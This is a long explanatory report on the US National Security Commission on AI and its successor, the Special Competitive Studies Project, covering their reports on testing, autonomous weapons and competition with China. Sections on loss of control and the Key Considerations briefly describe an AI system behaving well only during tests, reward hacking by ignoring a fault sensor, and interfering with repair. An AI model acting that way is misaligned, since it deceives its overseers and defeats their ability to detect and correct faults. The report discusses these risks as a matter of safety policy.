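# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Special Competitive Studies Project

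## The commission and the organization that followed it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 to study what AI meant for American defense and security. Its 15 members worked from 2019 to 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue its work. Much of the commission's staff joined the new organization.

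Both bodies told Washington that AI had to be trustworthy and that the United States had to stay ahead of China in it. How much weight they gave to each goal is harder to establish, partly because "safety" has several meanings and partly because the commission's subject was largely fixed before its members were appointed.

### What Congress asked for

A congressional commission cannot compel anyone to act, so its recommendations have an effect only if Congress or the executive branch later acts on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a commission as a temporary, independent body of several members that Congress establishes and at least partly appoints, that only advises or organizes a commemoration, and that reports back to Congress. It counts 174 of them since 1989, including the AI commission, the Syria Study Group and the Frederick Douglass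 Bicentennial Commission. Commissions give legislators outside expertise and a report that both parties can accept. Critics complain that commissions cost money, that they let Congress dodge hard decisions, and that decision-makers mostly ignore them.

Section 1051 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 created the commission. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. Congress passes an authorization act every year to set policy for the military, and attaches many other provisions to it. The 2019 act also created a commission on cyberspace and another on military aviation safety. The American Institute of Physics named Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind the AI provision.

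Congress wanted the members to work out what it would take to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* sets out the subjects that went with this instruction:

- national competitiveness
- ways to keep a technological advantage
- international trends in cooperation and competitiveness
- investment in research
- workforce and training
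- the risks of military use
- ethical concerns
- data standards and data sharing
- the future evolution of AI

Two of the nine items, military risk and ethics, are plainly about harm. Competitiveness appears twice, and the main instruction uses the verb "advance". Because the law assigned the commissioners to address competition, a final report that emphasized it would be weaker evidence of their own priorities than it might seem. Their choices where the law gave them discretion are better evidence. For example, they could have written a great deal or very little about military risk and still complied with the statute.

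According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), the act also required a Defense Department official both to speed up the development and fielding of AI and to help work out ethical and legal policies for its use in operations.

### Who sat on it

By law, the secretary of defense appointed two of the commission's 15 members, the secretary of commerce appointed one, and the chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees appointed the other 12. A ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so both parties made appointments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described this arrangement in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a case about access to the commission's records. Congress funded the commission with $10 million from the Defense Department's appropriation but made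 it an independent establishment in the executive branch rather than part of the department.

Schmidt's vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would serve. These were Andrew Moore of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon Web Services, and Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive. Counting Schmidt, five of the 15 commissioners came from large technology companies. Two more were investors. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist, and Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves US intelligence agencies. Darby got his seat after Senator Mark Warner withdrew his nomination of a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich.

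Research institutions supplied five members:

- Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory
- Kenneth Ford of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition
- José-Marie Griffiths of Dakota State University
- William Mark of SRI International
- Jason Matheny of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The last two seats went to former officials, Mignon Clyburn of the Federal Communications Commission and Katharina McFarland, who had overseen acquisition at the Pentagon.

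Yll Bajraktari ran the staff as executive director. He wrote in his *Letter from the Executive Director* that government departments had lent some of the staff, both military and civilian, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government.

### Two and a half years of reports

The commission began work in March 2019, already behind schedule. Congress had wanted an initial report within 180 days, a period that ended in February if counted from the day Trump signed the act. The initial report appeared in July. The commission sent Congress its interim report, due in August, on 4 November, after receiving more than 200 briefings, some of them classified.

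The interim report contained 27 initial judgments and seven principles. The first two principles made global leadership in AI a national security priority and called its adoption for national security an urgent imperative. The next three stated that government officials and business leaders shared responsibility for Americans' security, that the country should find talent at home and use it to attract the best people from abroad, and that any defense of America's lead against foreign threats must respect free enterprise, free inquiry and the free flow of ideas. The sixth acknowledged the technology's limits and the general wish for powerful, dependable and secure systems. The last required American uses of AI to follow American values, including the rule of law. The commission generally kept this order afterwards, putting leadership and speed before dependability and law, though the order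 of a list is weak evidence of priorities.

The commission also decided to give advice before its work ended, because the commissioners thought the technology was moving too fast and officials wanted help sooner. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), issued that March, had six headings: research spending, military applications, the workforce, hardware and 5G, cooperation with allies, and ethical and responsible AI. Their stated aim, in the covering letter, was to "accelerate U.S. efforts to win the AI competition".

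The commission issued a further 35 recommendations in July, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* again had six headings, with ethical and responsible AI again last. The commissioners wanted a university to train technologists for government, a part-time reserve corps of technical experts from private companies, and an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. They also made three recommendations on testing: a common testing framework for the Defense Department, tools for building tailored test beds, and test beds for commercial products that the military might buy. They put these three under research and development, next to proposals for sharing software and data more quickly, rather than under ethics.

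NSCAI published its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* in October 2020, the month the commission was originally supposed to end. By then, Congress had extended the commission by a year, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) noted in a second opinion in the records case, and had set a March 2021 deadline for the final report.

The commission met that deadline. Its members approved the final report unanimously and sent it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to a press release reprinted by Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report has 16 chapters in two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The commission then spent its remaining months trying to get its proposals adopted. Bajraktari said the commissioners would concentrate on the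 next defense authorization act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commission closed on 1 October 2021.

### The project

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project four days later, under his family's private foundation. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, submitted for a Senate forum on AI in late 2023, describes Bajraktari and Schmidt as co-founders and says the project was continuing the commission's mission and work.

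He also said that Henry Kissinger had urged them to set it up. They modeled it on the Special Studies Project of the late 1950s, which Kissinger led with Nelson Rockefeller and which Bajraktari considered pivotal in shaping American strategy for the Cold War. The choice shows that the founders were thinking of a long contest between great powers, and of a private group that could work out a national strategy for it.

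The project's stated mission is to make recommendations that "strengthen America's long-term competitiveness" as AI and other emerging technologies change security, the economy and society. It wants the country organized to win what it calls the techno-economic competition by 2030. Schmidt and his colleagues chose this subject themselves and put "competitive" in the project's name, whereas Congress had set the commission's subject by statute.

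They also made it broader than the commission. Its six panels cover foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology platforms. Schmidt remains chairman, and Bajraktari is president and chief executive. The board consists of Robert Work, the commission's former vice chair; Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. At the end of 2023 the project had about 30 full-time staff. The latest published figure is 52.

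The two bodies have little in common legally. The commission had an end date, members appointed by officials of both parties, and a duty to publish its reports. The project is a private nonprofit with none of these, and its leaders can take up or drop subjects as they choose.

### Generative AI and AGI

Generative AI became widely known between the two bodies' main reports. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or code from patterns they learned in training data. Most people first encountered them through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, over a year after the commission had closed. The commission's 2021 report therefore predates the products that most people now think of as AI. The project's September 2023 report, "Generative AI: The Future of Innovation Power", is about those products.

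Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, but it has become a matter for military planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the compromise defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026 would require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI and other advanced AI by 1 April 2026, with senior officers and officials as members.

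### Three meanings of safety

People who say they want safe AI may be worried about quite different things.

One worry is whether a system will reliably do what it was built to do, including under attack or in new conditions. For example, a program that identifies missile launchers in aerial photographs would be unreliable if it started flagging school buses when it snowed. Fixing such failures mostly takes engineering and a lot of testing. The commission called the testing TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), which checks that a system meets its specification and works for its intended use.

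Misuse is harm that people or states deliberately cause with AI. It can happen even when the system works perfectly. A program that writes convincing fraudulent emails is reliable from the fraudster's point of view, and more testing would only improve it.

Loss of control means that an advanced system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. This can happen without an attack or malicious use. Ordinary testing may not catch it, because a capable enough system could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

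These worries conflict with competitiveness to very different degrees. Reliability hardly conflicts with it at all, at least in principle, because no general wants a weapon that fails in the snow, and a military that can trust its software will adopt more of it, sooner. That would explain why the commissioners put testing under research and development in July 2020. Testing takes time, and somebody in a hurry may skimp on it, so someone still has to decide how much is enough. Even so, a commission that cared only about beating China would be as likely to write a long chapter on reliability as one that cared about safety for its own sake.

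Misuse is a less clear case because so much depends on who the misuser is. An export rule that keeps advanced chips from a Chinese military laboratory might prevent harm, but it also protects America's lead, so we can't tell from the rule alone which purpose it was meant to serve.

The conflict is sharpest over loss of control. Someone who took that risk seriously might want to slow down or agree on limits with a rival, and both make it harder to win a race. One answer is that competition serves safety, because a careful country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to take precautions, while a country that is behind can't. This argument works only if the leading country gives up some of its lead at some point, so it matters whether the commission or the project ever said when that should happen.

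The contents page of NSCAI's 2021 report has 16 short chapter summaries. According to these summaries, Chapter 7 covers reliability in terms of "justified confidence", the commission's standard for how well founded trust in a system must be before anyone depends on it. Chapter 1 covers misuse of AI by adversaries against the United States, and Chapter 4 covers the strategic risks of autonomous weapons. None of them mentions loss of control, though summaries this short could easily omit a passage on it.

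### What each kind of evidence can show

The reports are the best record of what the commissioners were prepared to sign, but because all 15 signed, the text doesn't show any disagreements among them. The laws that followed show which proposals were adopted, which depended on Congress as much as on the commission. The commission may have pushed just as hard for the proposals that failed. Careers are evidence of access. If the same people moved between the commission, the project and government, they had a chance to bring their views into government, but their careers don't show what they argued for there.

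Court and financial records offer evidence about openness and motive. An investor in AI companies has a reason to want the industry to grow, but may also sincerely believe that the country needs it to. Counting recommendations and dollars gives actual proportions, but the dollar amounts can mislead because a chip factory costs billions and a testing standard costs a few salaries. In public statements, a single speaker can raise fears that the 15 commissioners would not have agreed to print in a report, but can also tailor the remarks to the senators listening.

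## What the 2021 report says about testing and reliability

Chapter 7 of the 2021 report, on reliability, covers how a government department can tell whether an AI system will do its job, and what the department should do when it can't tell. It comes between chapters on hiring technical staff and on privacy and civil rights. The commissioners supported it with a much longer technical guide, the "Key Considerations", in an appendix.

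### Justified confidence

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* takes its central term from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on assurance for systems and software. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". Anyone with a stake in a system needs such grounds before depending on it, and heavier dependence requires stronger grounds.

A week's trial can be enough for a clerk who uses AI to sort email. A ship's crew that relies on AI to recognize incoming missiles needs far more, such as tests in bad weather, tests against decoys and a record of how often the system has been wrong. The crew may grow comfortable with a system that has worked well for a month in calm weather, but that is poor evidence that it will work in a storm.

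The rule is only comparative, so nobody can derive a minimum standard from it. The commissioners left users to judge how much confidence in the system is enough in the circumstances.

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) says that how much assurance a commander needs before using a system might vary with the situation. In combat, it may be reasonable to use a system that offers an immediate military advantage while knowing that it might fail. In other cases, a reasonable commander might want the highest assurances before putting lives at risk.

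Soldiers in combat depend on their equipment more than almost anyone, so this is consistent with the standard only if the commander compares the system with having no system. A warning program that misses one attack in ten is bad, but it may be much better than no warning. Weaker evidence can be acceptable because the alternative is worse, not because less is at stake. This reasoning is sound, but a commander in a hurry could also use it to excuse weak evidence, and the commissioners offered no rule for telling when it is justified.

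### Five problems and the proposed remedies

The commissioners sorted their recommendations into five areas.

Object-recognition systems can miss things that are there (false negatives) or report things that aren't (false positives). They are also brittle near the limits of their competence, open to attack, and sometimes biased. NSCAI wanted the federal government to spend more of its research money on security and robustness, and on methods that let users see whether a system is working as intended. It also wanted agencies to bring in experts from several fields to assess risks, and to build systems that limit the damage when an AI component fails. Each AI component would check the data it receives and the data it passes on, while a separate monitor looked for anomalies.

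People trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. It is also hard to measure how well a person and a machine perform together, or to decide when one should hand control to the other. The commissioners asked the national security research laboratories for a sustained program on these problems of human-AI teaming, including experiments with the people who would use the systems. They also wanted agencies to clarify what humans are responsible for and train all their staff. In *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association for this kind of research, lists delegated authority, predictability and trust among the issues that the commission wanted the government to keep studying.

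The commissioners judged that the testing methods for older systems could not show that AI would perform as intended, and that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness. They called for "an entirely new type of TEVV" (test, evaluation, verification and validation). They wanted the Defense Department to test continuously, make testing tools available across the department, build or update its test ranges, and rework how it sets requirements. They wanted NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, to publish and regularly update standards, metrics and tools for "qualified confidence" in models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes.

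In the January draft, the commissioners asked the Defense Department for a "sweeping package" of testing processes, methods and resources. In the final version, they said the department should "tailor and develop" its policies as AI systems grow in number, scope and complexity. The final wording is milder, but the commissioners also added the item about requirements.

Only the Defense Department had a dedicated official for responsible AI. In the other national security agencies, people mostly did this work part-time and as volunteers. The commissioners wanted a full-time senior official in every department or agency critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services. These officials would run training, give advice, coordinate with other agencies and shape purchasing policy, but their listed duties don't include stopping an unsafe system. The commissioners also wanted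 the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI policy, to have a standing body of experts to advise agencies.

The 2021 report says Congress and the public need to see that the government can catch critical flaws in AI systems before they cause a disaster. Yet departments complained that they couldn't see what their own systems were doing, and vendors wanted clearer rules on what to record. The report recommended that agencies extend their existing accountability policies to cover a system's whole life, from development onward. It also recommended that they audit their systems, review the riskiest ones, protect people who raise concerns, and let people affected by an AI system's actions appeal.

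Most of these requests are addressed to "agencies" in general. The ones about TEVV are more specific, which makes it easier to check later whether anyone carried them out. Some related proposals went instead to Congress, which can impose legal requirements that are harder to ignore than advice to an agency head. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) listed the NIST standards alongside a recommendation that Congress require AI risk assessments and impact assessments from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

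### Why older tests fall short

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so a tester can compare what the rules do with what the specification requires. In machine learning, developers train a model on examples, which produces a very large set of numbers that nobody chose individually. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* notes that such models are often hard to interpret and generalize poorly to data that differ fundamentally from their training data. A tester therefore mostly has to try cases and count the errors.

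That works badly near the limits of what a model can do. A model can score very well on average and still fail completely on a slightly unusual case. Testers usually don't know where those limits are, so they can't concentrate on them. An engineer can calculate roughly what load will break a bridge, but the 2021 report acknowledges in a footnote that there is less science on why, when and how AI systems fail.

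An opponent makes this worse by looking for the failures. He might corrupt the training data, fool a sensor, or query a model repeatedly to learn how it works internally. A random sample of test cases measures how often the system fails by chance, but it is much less useful for estimating how often the system will fail against somebody who picks the worst cases.

Finally, a test result can go out of date. The terrain changes, or the enemy repaints its vehicles. Some systems keep learning after the military starts using them. Developers also release improved models, and an improvement in one model can make another system that relies on its output perform worse.

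Here is an invented example to show how much this matters. Suppose a system scans 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That gives 95 correct alarms. But 1% of the other 99,900 objects is 999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are right is:

95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

The system has classified about 99% of all objects correctly, but more than nine out of ten of its alarms are wrong because targets are so rare. If 10,000 of the objects were targets, the same software with the same error rates would be right in about 91% of its alarms. You therefore can't tell much about a system's usefulness from its error rate until you know where somebody will use it.

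If the system is moved to new terrain, where the rocks look more like vehicles, and the false-alarm rate rises to 3%, it will raise 2,997 false alarms, and only about 3% of its alarms will be right. It will still find 95 of the 100 targets, so a tester who counted only missed targets would see no change. But the operators would have about 3,100 alarms to check instead of 1,100, and they might well start ignoring them, including the real ones.

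Adjusting the system's sensitivity has limited benefit because reducing false alarms usually means missing more targets. In this example, for the system to still find 95 targets and have half of its alarms be right, its false-alarm rate would have to be just under one in a thousand.

### The Key Considerations

The commission attached a first version of its technical guide to the July 2020 recommendations and an abridged version to the 2021 report. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) published the guide separately that April as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. Eric Horvitz had chaired the commission's work on ethics and responsible AI, in which Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths also took part.

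The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had statements of AI principles by then, but officials lacked agreed practice for carrying them out. The guide was meant as a minimum. According to the January draft, two subcommittees at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had already compared the department's practices with the guide.

The 2021 report advises developers to record where their data came from, what the data were for, and any cautions about reusing them. Developers should also describe the model, its intended uses, the other systems it depends on, and how they tested it, including their assumptions and results. An officer who inherits a system built to spot vehicles in a desert can then find out that nobody tested it in a forest.

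The record should also state when to test again. Horvitz and colleagues wanted retesting when someone uses a system in a different setting or when the system keeps learning in use. They gave the example of lighting, which may differ so much from the test conditions that the original results no longer apply.

Combining systems is another reason to retest. One system might track and classify objects, a second might rank them as targets, and a third might match them with weapons. Even if each passes its own tests, the chain could fail because the second system relies on an assumption about the first that is no longer true. Testers should therefore deliberately stress the connections between systems.

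After deployment, operators should continuously monitor whether a system's accuracy and fairness remain within acceptable limits. Monitoring uses bandwidth, computing power and storage. It can also give spies a new way in, so it needs protection too.

Horvitz and colleagues admitted that developers cannot test every combination of systems in advance, such as when American forces connect a system to an ally's at short notice. Some confidence then has to come from watching the combined system at work. This is realistic, but it is in tension with the standard behind chapter 7, that people should have grounds for confidence before they depend on a system.

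The guide is also good on who makes the choices. Somebody has to set the point at which a system raises an alarm, and that person is deciding whether missed targets or false alarms are worse. Horvitz and colleagues treated this as a value judgment and wanted officials to write down the reasons for it. (In explaining the trade-off they slipped, and wrote that finding more true cases often raises the number of false negatives. They presumably meant false positives.)

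The commission was skeptical that a human supervisor makes a system safe. People often defer to a computer and get used to approving its output without checking it. They may also freeze when a machine unexpectedly hands a task back to them. The commission therefore recommended auditing the person and the machine together.

The guide sets no maximum error rate or minimum test result, and perhaps it couldn't, because the right number depends so much on the use. But its practices were only recommendations, and an agency could follow most of them, document its work well, and still field a poor system. Horvitz and colleagues noted that no external oversight body existed specifically for AI in national security, and left open what to do about it.

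### Testing as a condition of adoption

Most of the 2021 report argues for speed. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* concludes that the United States "must act now to field AI systems". FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summarizes the report's main message as the need for the government to field AI quickly. Despite this urgency, the report also calls for more testing.

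The commission argues at the start of chapter 7 that if AI systems routinely fail, or are unpredictable in ways that do serious harm, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them, Congress won't fund them, and the public won't support them. By this reasoning, a military that skips testing will end up with less AI.

The introduction to the January draft quotes the basketball coach John Wooden's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". Hurrying would be dangerous if it caused Americans to lose confidence in AI's benefits. Delay would also be harmful, because it would leave the next generation with outdated tools against a modern enemy.

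This is a useful argument in Washington, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI is especially dangerous.

This reasoning justifies only enough testing to keep adopters willing to use a system, which could be much less than it takes to make the system safe.

People's trust depends on the failures they see. The commissioners warned that people over-trust machines, and an operator who trusts a bad system will keep using it. If a failure is rare but disastrous, confidence may stay high until it happens. Some people at risk, such as foreign civilians near a battlefield, have no say in whether a system is adopted.

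Competition weakens the argument further. An official who believes China is about to deploy a similar system may adopt an untested one because waiting seems worse. The commissioners' own warnings about delay would support him. Chapter 7 gives no evidence that unreliable systems get rejected, and I don't think it is obvious that they do.

 That is a gap in the case, since everything else in it rests on this one prediction.

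The Key Considerations have a broader basis, starting from privacy, fairness, human rights and the law of armed conflict. Horvitz and colleagues wanted agencies to list outcomes that a system must never produce, whether or not anyone would lose confidence over them. If a project can't meet its requirements, they wrote, that may be a reason to review whether to use AI for the task at all. The commission's technical advice therefore allowed for deciding against AI, though chapter 7 did not make any particular official responsible for that decision.

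### General intelligence and loss of control

Chapter 7 is about the AI systems of its time. Neither the January draft of the chapter nor the published summary mentions general intelligence, alignment or a system escaping human control. The word "control" appears only in passages about people and machines handing control of a task to each other.

The commissioners did discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier in the report. Their overview of the technology lists five research frontiers, the last headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". They opened that section by observing that AI's abilities have so far been narrow and deep, and fundamentally different from those of humans. On page 36 of the full report, they acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, which means getting a system's goals to match human values. This was probably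 one of the first such calls from an official American body.

The recommendations in chapter 7 don't give any agency the task of alignment research. The closest they come is funding for robustness and interpretability, which might help with alignment but which the commissioners justified on other grounds. The commissioners had room to say more about alignment, because the definition of AI that Congress gave them included systems designed to think or act like a human and systems that work without significant human oversight. They also knew how unreliable forecasts were, and remarked that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that write almost like humans.

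The Key Considerations come closer to the subject without mentioning AGI. The guide's first section, on "aligning" systems with American values and the rule of law, mostly covers matters like privacy and fairness. But Horvitz and colleagues also discussed what happens when developers give a system the wrong objective. They compared it to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

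The commission's list of unintentional failures includes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a program rewarded for reporting few faults might learn to ignore the fault sensor. The commission also warned that AI systems could interact in unexpected ways, including when American systems encounter an adversary's. It suggested that the United States might discuss common standards for safety testing with its strategic competitors, to reduce the chance of accidental escalation.

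The phrase "loss of control" appears once in the guide, in the title of a 2018 report by Richard Danzig on military technology. Horvitz and colleagues cited the report for its sample questions on risk assessment, in a passage about new technology being leaked, stolen or turned into a weapon.

Horvitz and colleagues covered unintended goals fairly well for 2021. They relied on monitoring, backup systems and further testing to correct a system that has gone wrong, all of which depend on the operators being able to see the fault and the system not interfering with the repair. They did not consider a system that behaves well only during tests. More testing of the kind in chapter 7 could make people more confident in such a system without making them any safer.

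## What the 2021 report says about China and autonomous weapons

The commissioners wanted the government to hurry mainly because they thought China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. Half of the 2021 report's chapters are about winning the competition. Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, is the hardest test of what they would give up for safety, because a ban would have restricted the United States as well as its rivals. They rejected a ban and asked for several narrower limits.

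### The case on China

The commissioners' estimates of China's progress in AI vary across the report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and the leader in some applications. The ninth chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, is more careful, noting that the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead. But it adds that the gap was closing quickly and that China had a reasonable chance of becoming the main center of AI innovation in the coming decade. The executive summary says China could pass the United States "if current trends do not change".

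These statements are compatible, since a country can be behind overall and even with its rival in many areas. But someone who read only the letter would probably think the two countries were about equal.

Most of the evidence in chapter 9 describes China's activity in technology. Chinese companies had made important advances in language processing and facial recognition. Chinese social media and shopping companies competed for users worldwide, and Chinese telecoms firms were building 5G networks abroad. Investors put huge sums into start-ups, researchers published many respected papers, and the government had AI plans for its ministries, universities and companies. These activities make China a serious competitor, but this evidence doesn't directly compare Chinese systems with American ones.

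The commissioners also said none of it would worry them on security grounds if China were not run by "a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". So their case depends on claims about China's intentions as well as its abilities.

The commissioners expected three kinds of harm if China won, of which the military one is the most concrete. At the time, finding and hitting a target generally meant passing data from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* predicts that AI will automate some of those steps. A side that still relied on people for all of them would be too slow against drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks directed by machines. They concluded that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster.

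The economic argument was that the country with the most productive economy would be best placed to lead the world, and that early leaders in AI would gain more because progress in AI builds on itself. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* adds that Chinese theft of technology costs the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year. That estimate came from a senior counterintelligence official, and its wide range suggests that nobody knew the actual figure.

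The commissioners feared that China's methods of surveillance and repression would spread. Schmidt and Work called its use of AI for these purposes at home a "chilling precedent" and said China was increasingly doing the same abroad. They also worried about democracies, writing that technology had already fueled extremism in America.

### Was the race exaggerated?

The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the report strengthened a belief, already common among senior officials of both parties, in a long struggle with China for global supremacy. Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could help start one, and that competitors would be tempted to cut corners on safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has argued that those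 companies use the supposed race with China to argue against regulation.

The last objection deserves to be taken seriously, since five of the 15 commissioners came from such companies, but it doesn't fit the text very well. The commissioners wanted a larger role for government, including more export controls, more screening of foreign investment and privacy protections built into AI. Their advice to the military came closest to deregulation. They asked for "more agile" purchasing, budgeting and oversight, and wanted senior defense officials to accept more uncertainty and risk when pursuing new technologies. That advice is hard to reconcile with chapter 7, on testing, but it concerns the Pentagon's own rules. A company that cited the report's argument about a race to avoid regulation would have to ignore many of its recommendations.

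The commissioners anticipated some of this criticism. They denied proposing a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of making civilian technology available to the military. They wrote that China's approach should not define America's.

Nearly six years into the decade, the United States is still ahead, though by less. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model scored about 9% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024, and less than 2% higher in February 2025. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, promoted an article welcoming the report's warning that American supremacy was not guaranteed. In its more recent material, CNAS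 describes the United States as still generally seen as ahead at the frontier.

The commissioners were therefore right that the gap was closing. It is harder to tell whether they exaggerated the danger, because their forecast depended on trends continuing, and the United States then changed some of them, notably by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. A Chinese lead in 2031 would confirm the forecast, but the absence of one wouldn't show that the commissioners had exaggerated, since their advice may have helped prevent it.

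The 2021 report's claim about early leads looks weaker. If progress in AI strongly favored whoever was ahead, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind after 2021, but they caught up. A lead of a few months may still matter in a war, but it is not the runaway advantage that would justify taking large risks to be first.

### How they proposed to win

The commissioners thought nobody in Washington was in charge of technology strategy. The National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office each had part of the job, leaving the president and vice president to settle disagreements among them. NSCAI wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the vice president and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. The council would write a national strategy for long-term American leadership in technology and reconcile security, economic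 and scientific priorities. Anyone worried about safety would have to raise it under one of those three headings.

Schmidt and Work considered the shortage of technical staff the biggest obstacle to the government buying and using AI for national security. For the country as a whole, NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021) recommends a second National Defense Education Act. The first, from the 1950s, greatly increased the number of American graduates and of science and mathematics teachers. The new one would pay for school programs, retraining and thousands of university fellowships.

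Training takes years, so the commissioners also wanted to attract more foreign experts with new visas, easier access to green cards and more freedom to change jobs. CSET, the Georgetown center where the commissioner Jason Matheny worked, noted that immigration was a large part of the recommendations. Many of the people the commissioners hoped to attract were Chinese. According to the commissioners, 85% to 90% of Chinese students who complete a doctorate at an American university stay in the country. Each one who stays is a gain for the United States and a loss for China, so in this case competition with China is a reason to be more open to immigration.

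The commissioners set a goal for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. A generation is one step in manufacturing technology that fits more transistors into the same area, and it typically takes two or three years.

The United States held this lead even though it no longer made the most advanced chips. According to Schmidt and Work, a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China, made the vast majority of them. WestExec, a consulting firm, quotes Work as saying at the report's launch that America was "110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". The commissioners therefore wanted several sources of advanced chips on American soil, which would need large federal subsidies.

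China has closed the gap in models but does not seem to have closed this one. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) puts SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC. An industry analyst quoted there said that Chinese companies had been two generations behind ten years earlier and still were. But this comparison is with a Taiwanese company, so it is weak evidence about whether the United States could manage without Taiwan.

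The commissioners also wanted to hold China back directly. A few companies, mostly in the Netherlands and Japan, make the machines that print the finest circuits. NSCAI returned to its 2020 proposal for an agreement with those two countries, under which officials would normally refuse licenses to send the best machines to China. The rule might prevent misuse, but the commissioners also meant it to protect a lead. They said openly that export controls should keep sensitive equipment from rivals and slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in technologies with defense uses.

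The commission proposed a separate control on American AI chips to stop their use in human rights violations.

People still disagree about whether controls on chipmaking machines work. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that they have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that they have pushed Chinese chipmakers to replace American machines with Chinese ones or with machines from other countries, which costs American toolmakers revenue they would have spent on research. Both could be true if China loses time now but depends less on America later. The commissioners warned that too much protection could stifle innovation and harm American competitiveness.

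The commissioners wanted an Emerging Technology Coalition of democracies and an international AI research institute based in the United States. They also wanted NATO members and Asian allies to adopt military AI at a similar pace, because forces with very different equipment have trouble fighting together.

Finally, the armed forces and intelligence agencies were to be "AI-ready" by 2025. In the Defense Department, this meant giving troops basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout their training, exercises and operations. By the end of 2021, the department was supposed to set performance goals for readiness and define a common network linking all the services. It would also drop weapons badly suited to AI-enabled war. This definition measures access to AI, so a unit could meet it with software that had not passed any serious test. The commissioners presumably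 relied on chapter 7 to prevent that.

### Limits on the rivalry

The commissioners proposed "targeted disentanglement," which meant separating the American and Chinese economies in a few sectors that matter for security and leaving most of the rest alone. They wrote that breaking the ties between the two countries' companies and universities could hurt Americans, and that those ties often benefited both sides and helped AI advance.

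On research, the 2021 report recommended that the federal government give extra scrutiny to visa applications from researchers and advanced students with ties to institutions linked to the armed forces or intelligence services of certain countries. The government would also share information with allies about harmful collaborations with organizations linked to the Chinese military. Most joint research would continue, partly because it let Americans see what the best Chinese scientists were doing.

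NSCAI also called for a regular, high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. The two governments would look for joint projects in areas such as climate change and disaster relief, and each could raise concerns about particular uses of AI. Schmidt and Work were happy to "race together" with partners toward benefits like new vaccines.

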